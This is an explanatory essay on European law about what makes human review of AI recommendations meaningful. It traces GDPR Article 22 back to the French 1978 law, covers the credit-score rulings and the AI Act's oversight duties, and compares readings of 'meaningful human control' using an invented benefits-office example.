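# What counts as meaningful human scrutiny of AI recommendations in fundamental-rights law

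## What a human reviewer does, and which rights depend on it

Public bodies and companies across Europe use software to assess people, such as applicants for a benefit, travellers at a border and workers on a delivery platform. Often the software only produces an AI recommendation, meaning a score, flag, ranking or proposed outcome about a person, and a human is meant to decide. European law applies different rules to a decision in which a person took a real part than to one that a machine made alone. Regulators, courts and scholars call human scrutiny "meaningful" when it is real enough to change which rules apply, but they disagree about what that requires.

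### A benefits office with 500 flags

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent (the office and all figures are invented). A tool flags 500 claims as suspicious, of which 140 are fraudulent and 360 are honest. The flags are informative, because they include 140 of the 200 frauds and a flagged claim is fraudulent 28% of the time, against 2% for claims as a whole. Still, 72% of the flags are wrong. The tool flags fewer than 4% of honest claimants, but they make up most of the flags because they outnumber fraudulent claimants by 49 to 1 overall.

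Each flag goes to a caseworker, who has a few minutes for it. The screen shows the claim, the flag and perhaps a line about what triggered it, such as a declared income that does not match a tax record. The caseworker can clear the claim, refuse it, or write to the claimant for an explanation. Writing takes the longest, but in many files it is the only way to tell fraud from a clerical error. The flagged claims include 360 honest ones and 140 fraudulent ones, so a caseworker who treats every flag the same way will either refuse all the honest claimants or pay all the fraudulent claims. The caseworker never sees the 60 fraudulent claims that the tool missed, so reviewing the flags more carefully will not find them.

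How much of this a caseworker can do depends on the office. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection inside the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two cases in which reviewers had formal power but little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisors could override the category, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking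 the notices, but many sent them out without checking them properly, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

A human review that exists on paper but has no real influence on outcomes is a token review. It is easy to confuse with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, suggests that people follow computers because the advice seems infallible and because following it lets them minimise their own responsibility. But a Polish advisor whose manager forbade overrides might have seen that a category was wrong, while a caseworker with full authority and enough time can still defer to the system's output. More time and firmer authority would help the advisor but might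 not stop the caseworker from deferring.

### Before the decision or after it

The caseworker in the example reviews the case before the decision, when the claimant has not yet lost anything. If this review is genuine, it keeps the decision from being solely automated. The office could instead use review after the decision, letting the tool stop payments by itself and having a person look only at cases in which a claimant objects.

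The EDPS considers that oversight can matter most before an output takes effect. If a police system picks out innocent people for arrest and search, they have already been harmed by the time an officer releases them. A family whose benefit stops in March may get it back in May but still have missed the rent. Review after the decision also depends on the affected person to start it, and that person may not know there is anything to object to. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank customer whose loan application is automatically rejected on a website. The customer does not see why, and cannot see whether the system rejects a disproportionate share of women.

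The later review does have advantages, because the reviewer considers one disputed case instead of a queue of 500, and the claimant can supply information missing from the file.

### The rights at stake and the laws behind them

Four legal instruments recur throughout the subject.

- The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) is a treaty of 1950 that binds the member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU to which every EU state belongs.
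- The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union is the EU's bill of rights, legally binding since 2009; it binds the EU's institutions always and its member states only when they implement EU law.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an EU law of 2016 on the use of personal data, and it binds the organisations, public or private, that decide how and why to use such data ("controllers").
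- The AI Act is an EU law of 2024 that binds those who develop and sell AI systems ("providers") and those who use them ("deployers"), with most of its duties confined to "high-risk" systems.

The AI Act's high-risk areas include public benefits, asylum, education, employment and law enforcement, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, its term for people monitoring, interpreting, overriding and stopping them. In June 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, gave final approval to a package of amendments to the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

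A right depends on the reviewer when nobody else can correct an error before it takes effect. FRA gives the example of a system that assesses an asylum applicant's language to help establish their country of origin. If the system makes an error, perhaps because of bias, and the officials who use its output do not correct it, the right to asylum is at risk.

A claimant wrongly refused by the benefits office could rely on several articles of the Charter (European Union, 2016), none of which mentions a human reviewer. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, and arguments that a machine alone should not judge a person tend to start there. Articles 7 and 8 protect private life and personal data, and Article 8 gives people the right to see the data held on them and have mistakes corrected. If an outdated tax record triggered the flag, the caseworker is the first person who could notice. Article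 34 recognises the entitlement to social security.

The right to good administration, in Article 41, is the right most closely connected with what a caseworker does. It includes a person's right to be heard before any individual measure that would affect them adversely, which is a form of review before the decision. It also includes their right to see their file and the administration's duty to give reasons. Article 41 applies only to the EU's own institutions and bodies, so it does not directly cover a benefits office, which is a national authority. The usual solution, given in the foreword to Mihaescu Evans's *The right to good administration at the crossroads of the various sources*, is that good administration is also a general principle of EU law, which Article 41 codifies only in part. The principle can therefore bind a national office when it applies EU law. Article 47 then gives anyone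 whose EU-law rights have been violated an effective remedy before a tribunal, but a tribunal can do little to review a refusal if the only reason given is a score.

Reviewing files one at a time is a poor way to protect the right to non-discrimination in Article 21. Suppose that most of the 360 honest people with flags belong to one small ethnic minority. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that European law forbids indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without an objective justification, whether or not the harm is intended. He adds that such discrimination can stay hidden from both the organisation and the victim. A caseworker who opens one file at a time sees 500 separate claims and no pattern, so somebody has to count how many people from each group were flagged, as a separate task from reviewing the files.

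Assessing whether the Charter applies to a particular national decision is "far from easy", as FRA notes in its training manual on the subject. The office in the example applies the GDPR when it scores people's personal data, so the Charter applies at least to the scoring. The refusal may also rest on a purely national welfare rule, and it is less clear that the Charter applies to that rule. The ECHR binds the state whether or not EU law applies. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, Charter rights that correspond to ECHR rights have the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect people further. The European Court of Human Rights has derived data protection principles from the Convention's right to private life, and Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights.

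### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) is the provision in these laws that depends most directly on whether a person is involved. It has a forerunner in a French law of 1978.

Under paragraph 1, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated use of data to assess a person. The right therefore applies only when there is a decision, no human has a real part in it, and its effect is serious. Refusing a benefit clearly has a serious effect, and the argument is nearly always about whether there was a decision and whether a human had a real part in it.

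Paragraph 2 lifts the rule when the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, when EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on contract or consent must put suitable safeguards in place, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. This is the legal basis for review after the decision. The paragraph does not cover decisions that a law authorises, which matters for the benefits office. A claimant has no contract with the office, and someone who needs the money can hardly consent freely, so the office would need a law authorising it to refuse claims automatically. That law would then set the claimant's safeguards, and Article 22 requires only that they be "suitable".

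Under paragraph 4, the automated decisions that paragraph 2 permits may not be based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a substantial public interest grounded in law justifies it. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards.

Human involvement therefore matters at two points in Article 22. Under paragraph 1, it takes a decision outside the rule altogether, and under paragraph 3, human intervention is a remedy within the rule. This gives the benefits office a motive to describe its caseworkers' checks as real, because if they are, the refusals are not solely automated and neither the general rule nor its safeguards apply. If the checks are token, the office has been making solely automated decisions and needs one of the three exceptions. The EDPS warns against assuming that a decision is not automated just because a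 human has the last word. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it suggests that organisations presume automation by default and treat the system as if it acted alone. This is practical advice, and the document disclaims any legal interpretation.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend it as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a controller treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. An early Council draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on the package.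 White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that negotiations between the institutions must wait until the European Parliament settles its own position. The 2016 text therefore still applies.

### Four readings of "meaningful"

Article 22 does not contain the word "meaningful". People who use the word to explain the article, or human oversight more widely, mean at least four different things by it. The names below are for convenience and have no legal standing.

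On the authority reading, review is meaningful if the reviewer has the power, competence, information and time to change the outcome. An inspector who took this view would examine the caseworker's mandate, training, on-screen information and workload, and might not read any individual case files.

On the own-judgment reading, review is meaningful if the reviewer weighs the whole case and reaches their own conclusion. The reviewer can treat the flag as one item among others, but merely checking whether it looks plausible is not enough.

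Under the reasons reading, human review is meaningful if the reviewer can give reasons for the outcome that the affected person can contest and a court can test. "The system flagged this claim" does not meet this standard. "The rent you declared is twice the rent on your lease" does, because the claimant can answer it by producing a newer lease.

On the results reading, review is meaningful if it measurably catches errors and unfair outcomes. The measure is how many of the 360 honest claimants get their money, and how many fraudulent claims are paid as well.

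Writers on the subject move between these readings, sometimes within one document. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, which is close to the results reading. It then takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. The first three belong to the authority reading. The fourth covers cases like Robodebt, where, by the EDPS's account, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but management directed them toward other priorities.

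The readings can give different answers about the same caseworker. Suppose a caseworker has long experience, full power to clear any claim, a complete file and no quota, but trusts the tool and confirms each flag at a glance. These conditions satisfy the authority reading, whatever the caseworker does with them. Yet nobody has weighed the cases, nobody could explain a refusal except by pointing to the flag, and all 360 honest claimants lose their benefit.

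Suppose next that the same caseworker reads every file in full and forms and records a view, but believes, as the tool's designers did, that irregular earnings are a sign of fraud. Honest seasonal workers now receive careful refusals, with grounds they can dispute in court. This review satisfies the own-judgment and reasons readings, but the number of honest people refused may be almost the same as before.

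Or the caseworker suspects that the tool often wrongly flags people with two employers, and so clears all of those flags and confirms all the others without reading any of them. If the suspicion is right, many honest people get their money, and on the results reading this is the best review of the three. Claimants with two employers have nothing to complain of, but a claimant with one employer who was refused on a flag that nobody examined has a serious complaint, and would need the own-judgment or the reasons reading to make it.

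## The rule against decisions made by machine alone, 1978 to 2016

Article 22 descends from a French law of January 1978 on computing, files and liberties. That law followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to use a single identifier for each person across all public registers. After an outcry in early 1974, the prime minister forbade officials to link further files without his permission and asked for a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in France where computers had already harmed anyone's liberties. It was more concerned about the files then in preparation, some of which would hold tens of millions of records.

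### The French law of 1978

The commission was alarmed by the common claim that computers do not make mistakes. Data can be wrong, and a false inference can be formally correct, but a computer cannot be surprised by either. Its results would still carry authority, which the people using them would usually have an interest in invoking. The commission also feared that a technique built on combinations of yes and no would sort people into categories and miss whatever depended on feeling or morality. Leaving the appraisal of human situations entirely to the machine would be a *démission*, an abdication. The commission accepted computers as a way to prepare decisions, provided that a person really exercised judgment before deciding. This condition is close to the own-judgment reading.

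*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints the government's bill of August 1976 and the later drafts of the rule. The bill barred courts and public authorities from basing a decision that appraised human behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 2 of the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), extends the rule to private decision-makers and narrows it to processing that defines a person's "profile or personality". It also drops the word "sole" for courts, so a judge may not base a decision that appraises behaviour even partly on a computed profile. Officials, banks and employers may use one as long as it is not the only basis for the decision.

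A Senate committee report of 1977 gives some of the reasons for the rule. According to Djeffal, its author had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their humane character. He conceded that human decisions are fallible too, but objected to a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone has to interpret the law. Better software would not have answered this objection, because it did not depend on machines making more mistakes than officials.

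Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the data and reasoning used in automated processing when someone relied on the results against them. It applied whether or not a person also took part in the decision. A claimant refused by a caseworker who had relied on an automated flag could have used Article 3 even if Article 2 did not apply. European law later extended the rule in Article 2 to every member state, but it guaranteed the right to know the reasoning only for solely automated decisions.

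### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

Few countries copied the French rule at first. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) lists only Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. The rule spread through Directive 95/46/EC, the 1995 data protection law that the GDPR later replaced. A directive obliges member states to pass their own laws, so each had to write a version of the rule.

The first draft was part of the European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990). It gave people a right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed their conduct solely from a computed profile. The draft article had no exceptions and left out the stricter French rule for courts. The Commission said it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that mattered to them. In the explanation, as quoted by Bygrave, it said that institutions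 that decided solely from a person's "data shadow" would deprive that person of the capacity to influence the decision.

The amended proposal of October 1992 added a different reason, which was that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, including the "expert systems" of the time, and so abdicate responsibility. Such output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". Data processing could assist a decision, the Commission wrote, but "human judgment must have its place". Its example of a decision without that judgment was an employer rejecting a job-seeker solely because of the results of a computerised psychological test. A bank could approve loans automatically, but if the score was negative it should, for example, put off its final answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

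The two reasons call for different remedies. Lost influence is remedied by giving the applicant a chance to speak to someone who will listen, while abdication is remedied by having the official think independently, which the official could do without hearing from the applicant. The second reason also extends further than the rule it was meant to support. An official who gives a score too much weight is still a human decision-maker, so a rule about decisions based *solely* on automated processing may not cover that official. The Commission's commentary on the 1992 draft came closer to covering this case, describing a scale on which the required share of human judgment would rise with the danger to the individual. The draft article itself contained only a rule and exceptions.

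Those exceptions began with a proposal by the European Parliament to allow automated decisions where the person consented or where a contract was involved. The Commission rejected consent because a job-seeker and an employer do not bargain as equals. It accepted the contract exception on conditions, and added an exception for decisions authorised by a law that protected the person's interests.

Under the final text of Article 15(1), four conditions had to be met:

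- someone had made a decision about a person;
- the decision had legal effects for that person or affected them significantly;
- it was based solely on automated processing of data;
- the processing was intended to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

Article 15(2) allowed such a decision under a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if suitable safeguards existed, such as arrangements for them to give their point of view. Bygrave argued that the people responsible for the decision would have to receive that point of view and take it into account before the decision became final. Otherwise the arrangement would do little to protect the person's influence over the decision, which the Commission had wanted to preserve.

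### Why the rule was hardly used

FIDIS, a European research network on identity, looked for case law on Article 15 and found none. Bygrave, who had expected difficulties, compared the right to "a house of cards" because it collapsed if any one of its four conditions failed. Neither the Directive nor its drafting papers explained those conditions well. It was unclear, for instance, whether refusing a pension on the basis of income and assets alone involved an evaluation of "personal aspects". Fully automated decisions of this kind also still seemed far from widespread in 2000.

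In Bygrave's view, a person who successfully objected could make the organisation critically review the criteria behind the decision, but could not make it change them. Applicants who were accepted might have no claim even if the process had treated them badly. For example, someone hired on the strength of a psychometric test alone would have got what they asked for, even if the test was demeaning or failed to show that they were fit for a better post.

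The word "solely" left the largest gap in the rule. On a completely strict reading, the rule would never apply, because people write the programs and so no decision is wholly automatic. A looser reading would still let an organisation avoid the rule by having someone sign the decision. Bygrave proposed a reading between these two, in which a decision is solely automated if no person exercises any real influence on its outcome. A decision formally attributed to an official would still count if nobody had actively assessed the computer's result before it became the decision. Under this test, the rule still covers the office whose caseworker confirms each flag at a glance. But the Directive did not contain the test, and an affected person would seldom know what the office had done with the score before sending the letter.

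Even on Bygrave's reading, the rule does not cover decisions by an official who examines the file but defers too readily to the score. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that many of the risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. The law nevertheless reserved this protection for fully automated decisions.

### The German credit-score ruling of 2014

The gap mattered most where one organisation computed a score and another acted on it. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a claim against SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The claimant was a woman whose car loan had at first fallen through. SCHUFA had told her which data it held and which it had used to calculate her credit scores, but she also wanted to know how much weight it had given each item and which comparison groups it had placed her in.

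The court dismissed the claim. Under the German data protection statute, SCHUFA had to disclose the personal data used to calculate the score, but it could keep the formula secret, including the weights and the comparison groups. The court concluded that the legislature had intended to protect trade secrets in this way.

European law might have given her more, because Article 12 of the Directive guaranteed knowledge of the "logic involved" at least for the automated decisions covered by Article 15. But the court held that scoring counts as such a decision only if the body responsible for the outcome acts on the score alone, without examining the substance further. A score does not qualify if it is only a basis for a decision that a person still has to make.

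This reasoning follows the wording of Article 15 closely, and a lender may indeed weigh a score against other things. It also fits a sentence the German legislature added to its statute in 2009, which says that a decision is solely automated in particular when no natural person has evaluated the substance and decided on that basis. But applicants could get little from either the agency or the lender, because only the agency knew the formula and, in the court's view, only the lender made the decision. The lender could also avoid the rule by having an employee look at the application. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in its own SCHUFA judgment of 2023.

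### The drafting of Article 22

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. Its draft article kept "solely" but replaced "decision" with "measure". According to CR-online, this change was meant to extend the ban to profiling in general. The draft also accepted consent as an exception, which the Commission had refused twenty years earlier, and named "the right to obtain human intervention" as an example of a safeguard for contracts.

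The European Parliament's version of March 2014 would have gone much further. Profiling that led to measures with legal or similarly significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. It had to include human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached afterward. Under this text the benefits office could not have relied on a quick confirmation of each flag, because the flag would still have been the predominant basis for the refusal. Djeffal considers the draft even stricter than the French law.

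Little of this survived the negotiations with the Council. The final article returned to "decision", dropped "predominantly" and turned Parliament's human assessment into the right to human intervention in paragraph 3. It is wider than Article 15 in one respect, because the processing no longer has to evaluate personal aspects, and "including profiling" only gives an example. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged the new article stronger on its face than the old one but doubted that it would have much practical effect.

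Parliament's explanation moved to Recital 71. A recital is part of a law's preamble, so it can help courts interpret the articles but cannot add duties to them. The recital's two examples of solely automated decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment "without any human intervention". Its list of safeguards includes an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment". In Parliament's draft, that assessment was clearly a human one. The recital mentions no human assessment, so it is unclear whether the explanation should cover the machine's evaluation, a reviewer's, or both.

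The GDPR uses the word "meaningful" in Articles 13 to 15 to describe the information that people must receive about the logic of an automated decision. Article 22 does not describe the quality of human intervention. It also leaves open how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated, and whether a person who intervenes afterwards needs the power to reverse the outcome. The 2012 draft would have let the Commission specify the safeguards later, but the final text dropped that power. Under another article, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, is responsible for issuing guidelines on the exceptions in Article 22(2), but is not required to define "solely".

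Djeffal sees an advantage in the open wording. He reads Article 22 as a duty to build people's rights and interests into the design of each system, with safeguards that suit it. A full explanation might suit a credit refusal, for example, but fully explaining how tax returns are selected for inspection could help evaders avoid selection. Independent oversight might protect people better there. This is a good argument against a fixed list of safeguards, but it is less help to a caseworker or court deciding whether a particular check was enough.

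### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that the affected person must invoke. If it is a prohibition, an organisation breaks the law whenever it makes a solely automated decision with serious effects and no exception applies. Otherwise, the organisation may go ahead until the person objects.

The wording of Article 22(1) favours a right over a prohibition. It gives a person "the right not to be subject" to such a decision, and it appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, in a section whose heading begins with the right to object. Bygrave had also read its predecessor, Article 15, as a right that each person could choose whether to exercise, though states were free to go further. Norway enacted a right and Belgium a prohibition. The EU's directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, expressly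 tells member states to prohibit solely automated decisions, so the legislators evidently could have written a prohibition into Article 22 if they had wanted one.

The case for reading Article 22(1) as a prohibition rests on how the article's paragraphs fit together. If it were only a right to invoke, an organisation could make automated decisions until someone objected, and would hardly need explicit consent, one of the exceptions in paragraph 2. The safeguards in paragraph 3 are even harder to explain on that reading. They come only with the contract and consent exceptions, so a person who had not objected could face an automated decision that met no exception and have no safeguards under paragraph 3, which would leave the least justified decisions with the least protection. Under Recital 71, automated decision-making also "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which implies that it is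 otherwise forbidden.

There is also a practical argument against a right. Djeffal points out that organisations face much less risk of legal action if enforcement depends on individuals, and may be tempted to break the rule in the hope that nobody complains. Explicit consent already provides for people who prefer a quick automated answer, a group that supporters of a right could cite in reply.

The argument from structure is stronger, because the words "right not to be subject" can describe a protection that people have without asking for it, whereas the other reading leaves paragraphs 2 and 3 with little purpose. The national regulators took this view in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), and the Court of Justice confirmed it in the SCHUFA judgment, holding that nobody has to invoke the prohibition individually. A benefits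 office that gives its decisions only token review and has no exception to rely on therefore breaks the law with its first refusal, even if no claimant complains.

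## The claim that rights require guaranteed human control, 2013 to 2026

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, rather than from data protection law. People now use it in many other contexts, as Veluwenkamp notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). In European AI ethics, it became part of the broad claim that AI can respect people's rights only under guaranteed human control.

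### From weapons to European AI ethics

*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, used the phrase "meaningful human control" to criticise British weapons policy. The government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under "human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence document had said it was "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports possible targets to one that fires based on its own sensors, and had suggested that firing this way could be legal. The group replied that a promise of human control alone rules out very little, because a person always sets some parameters of a mission. Bygrave had found a similar problem with the word "solely" in data protection law.

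Article 36 therefore set three minimum requirements for each individual attack. The operator and planners must have adequate information, including why the system suggested a particular target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer indicates it. These requirements would transfer easily to a benefits office, where they come close to the authority reading.

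The phrase soon spread in a less specific form. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the UN Human Rights Council that human rights require people to keep meaningful control over weapons of war, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

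In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the European Commission, extended the idea to AI in general. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) observed that the software in autonomous weapons is not very different from software in civilian use. The group based its argument on human dignity rather than on the law of war. It argued that dignity is the foundation of human rights and implies that "meaningful human intervention and participation must be possible" in matters that concern people. The group concluded that it would be wrong to manage and decide about humans in the way we do about objects or data, even if the technology allowed it.

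This version covers far more than Article 36's did, since most uses of AI concern people in some way. It also requires less in each case, because human intervention need only be possible, while Article 36 wanted a person to act before every attack.

The Commission had just announced that a new expert group would build on the statement when drafting ethics guidelines, Wired-Gov reported. This group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, published its guidelines on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). One of their requirements is "human agency and oversight", which is based on respect for human autonomy.

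*Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) quotes the three arrangements that the guidelines allow. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the guidelines describe as neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene during design and then monitor the system in operation. With a "human in command", people oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether and when to use it. The less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance the guidelines require. Koulu thinks the guidelines imply that human control is all that ethical AI needs. That seems too harsh, since the guidelines let testing make up for weaker oversight, but she is right that they say little about whether the overseers will succeed.

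The AI Act later changed the stated purpose of human oversight again. As Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi point out in *Better together?* (2025), oversight under the Act is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the oversight article does not mention autonomy.

### What the claim says

The claim is that an AI system that affects people can respect their rights only if it is under human control. The claim does not imply that every system under human control respects people's rights. "Guaranteed" means that the control must not depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the system.

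This still leaves open who must control what. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) describes a range of meanings for "meaningful human control". In the narrowest, a person presses a button each time someone uses the system. The broadest covers oversight of how organisations produce, buy and use AI. At the benefits office, the human in control might be the caseworker, the tool's designer, the minister who approved it or even the claimant. They might control the data the tool learned from, the individual flags, or whether such a tool is used for benefits at all. "Meaningful" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the quality of the control, the competence of the person or the importance of what they control. A caseworker who can reject any flag but cannot question the assumption that irregular earnings are suspicious has control in only some of these senses.

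The strong version of the claim requires a competent person to judge each case before the decision takes effect. The weak version requires only that identifiable people understand the system, decide whether and how to use it, and can change or stop it.

### Four arguments for human control

The first argument, from dignity, is that no machine should judge a person. It holds that people can set their own standards and act on reasons, and that only another person can judge them with proper regard for those capacities. On this view, a system that sorts claimants by their data treats them as objects, however accurate it is. The argument supports the own-judgment reading, because a caseworker who confirms flags at a glance leaves the judging to the tool.

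The argument's weak point is its premise that the machine is what offends dignity. If a claimant's income is above the legal limit, it is hard to see what they lose when a computer does the calculation. An official who refuses everyone from a certain street treats people as objects without using a computer. The argument is most convincing when a decision assesses someone's honesty or character. The French law of 1978 was similarly limited to decisions that assessed human behaviour.

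When a decision harms someone's rights, somebody should have to answer for it. Machines cannot feel blame or pay compensation, and it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not control, so somebody must have control. Otherwise there may be a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no moral agent is responsible. This argument mostly supports the authority reading, since a person can fairly answer only for what they had the power and information to prevent.

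But the law can make an organisation liable without finding an individual who controlled the outcome. The GDPR places its duties on the controller, which in the example is the benefits office, regardless of who opened the file. The argument is stronger for criminal or moral blame, which usually requires that a particular person knew what was happening and could have acted differently. Davidovic also distinguishes responsibility from accountability, which may require only knowing why a decision went one way and not the other. A technical tool that explains the output might sometimes provide that knowledge. Someone who mainly wants accountability in this sense has a reason to prefer the reasons reading.

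**Individual justice.** Rules, including those a system learns from data, pick out features that many cases share. No list of features covers everything that could matter, so rules will treat some people unfairly unless somebody looks at their particular circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues make a closely related argument about empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home. The teacher can then offer a later deadline or another form of assessment, which a system that applied one standard to every student would not do.

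This argument also supports the own-judgment reading, but it requires more than careful reading of the file. The teacher learned what mattered by talking to the student, and the caseworker may likewise have to write to the claimant. The argument depends on the law leaving some discretion, since a caseworker cannot waive an income limit out of sympathy. Discretion can also lead to favouritism, and Corrêa and colleagues themselves distinguish empathy from fairness, which they associate with consistent standards.

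One of the four arguments for human review is that people can recognise and correct some of an AI system's mistakes, and corrections are most useful before anyone suffers harm. At some borders, for example, police officers review the output of systems that screen passenger records, partly because the output is only a probability. Whether this argument, the results reading, justifies human review depends on the facts. If reviewers remove more good outcomes than bad ones, it counts against having them. The other three arguments do not depend on measured accuracy in the same way.

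### Different purposes, different places for the human

Davidovic thinks general calls for meaningful human control are unhelpful because they leave out what the control is for. She lists five purposes, and each would put people in a different place.

If the purpose of human control is safety, people should be placed wherever testing shows that they make the system safer, which may be far from the individual decision. If the purpose is responsibility, an institution has more freedom, and even an arbitrary assignment may be enough if it is clear. Dignity is more demanding. For weapons, on most accounts, it requires a person to be the last link in the chain before someone dies. For democratic engagement and consent, the people affected should have some of the control. Davidovic gives the example of parole, where even a risk tool with small and equal error rates across racial groups might need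 to be transparent enough for prisoners to challenge their scores. This argument also supports the reasons reading, and it applies even if the tool is accurate.

The last purpose Davidovic gives for human control is institutional stability, for which the appearance of control can be enough. A self-driving vehicle might keep a human backup who makes no statistical difference to safety, because pedestrians trust it more that way. She leaves open whether that is a good reason. In a benefits office, the same reasoning would mean deliberately setting up token review.

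### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two conditions for systems that combine people and machines. They regard both as necessary. (Van den Hoven was also the rapporteur for the European Group on Ethics' statement, which appeared nine days after this paper.)

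The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A system that has been right so far meets this condition only if its output would have been different had the facts differed in a way that mattered. In one example, a program seems to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it does so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was never tracking wolves.

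At the benefits office, an honest seasonal worker and a fraudulent claimant might have the same irregular earnings, and the tool would flag both. If the caseworker confirms every flag, the worker's honesty makes no difference to the outcome, and the office is tracking irregular earnings just as the program tracked snow. If the caseworker instead writes to both claimants and pays whoever can produce genuine payslips, honesty does affect the outcome, so the office as a whole tracks what matters even though the tool alone does not.

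The two philosophers require a system to be reliable enough for its purpose, not perfectly reliable. In the example, 28% of flagged claims are fraudulent. That may be a good enough reason to send a letter, but it is a very poor reason to stop someone's income. The philosophers also suggest changing a system's surroundings when it cannot cope with them, for instance by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. The office could similarly limit the tool to mismatches that a claimant can clear up with a document.

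The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or can understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, so a responsibility gap remains.

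The same could easily happen in the benefits office. The tool's designers know 72% of the flags are wrong but assume caseworkers will catch the errors, while the caseworkers know they sign the refusals but believe the flags are usually right. Telling the caseworkers the error rate would help if they also had time to act on it. A department head who knew the rate and accepted responsibility for using the tool could also satisfy the tracing condition.

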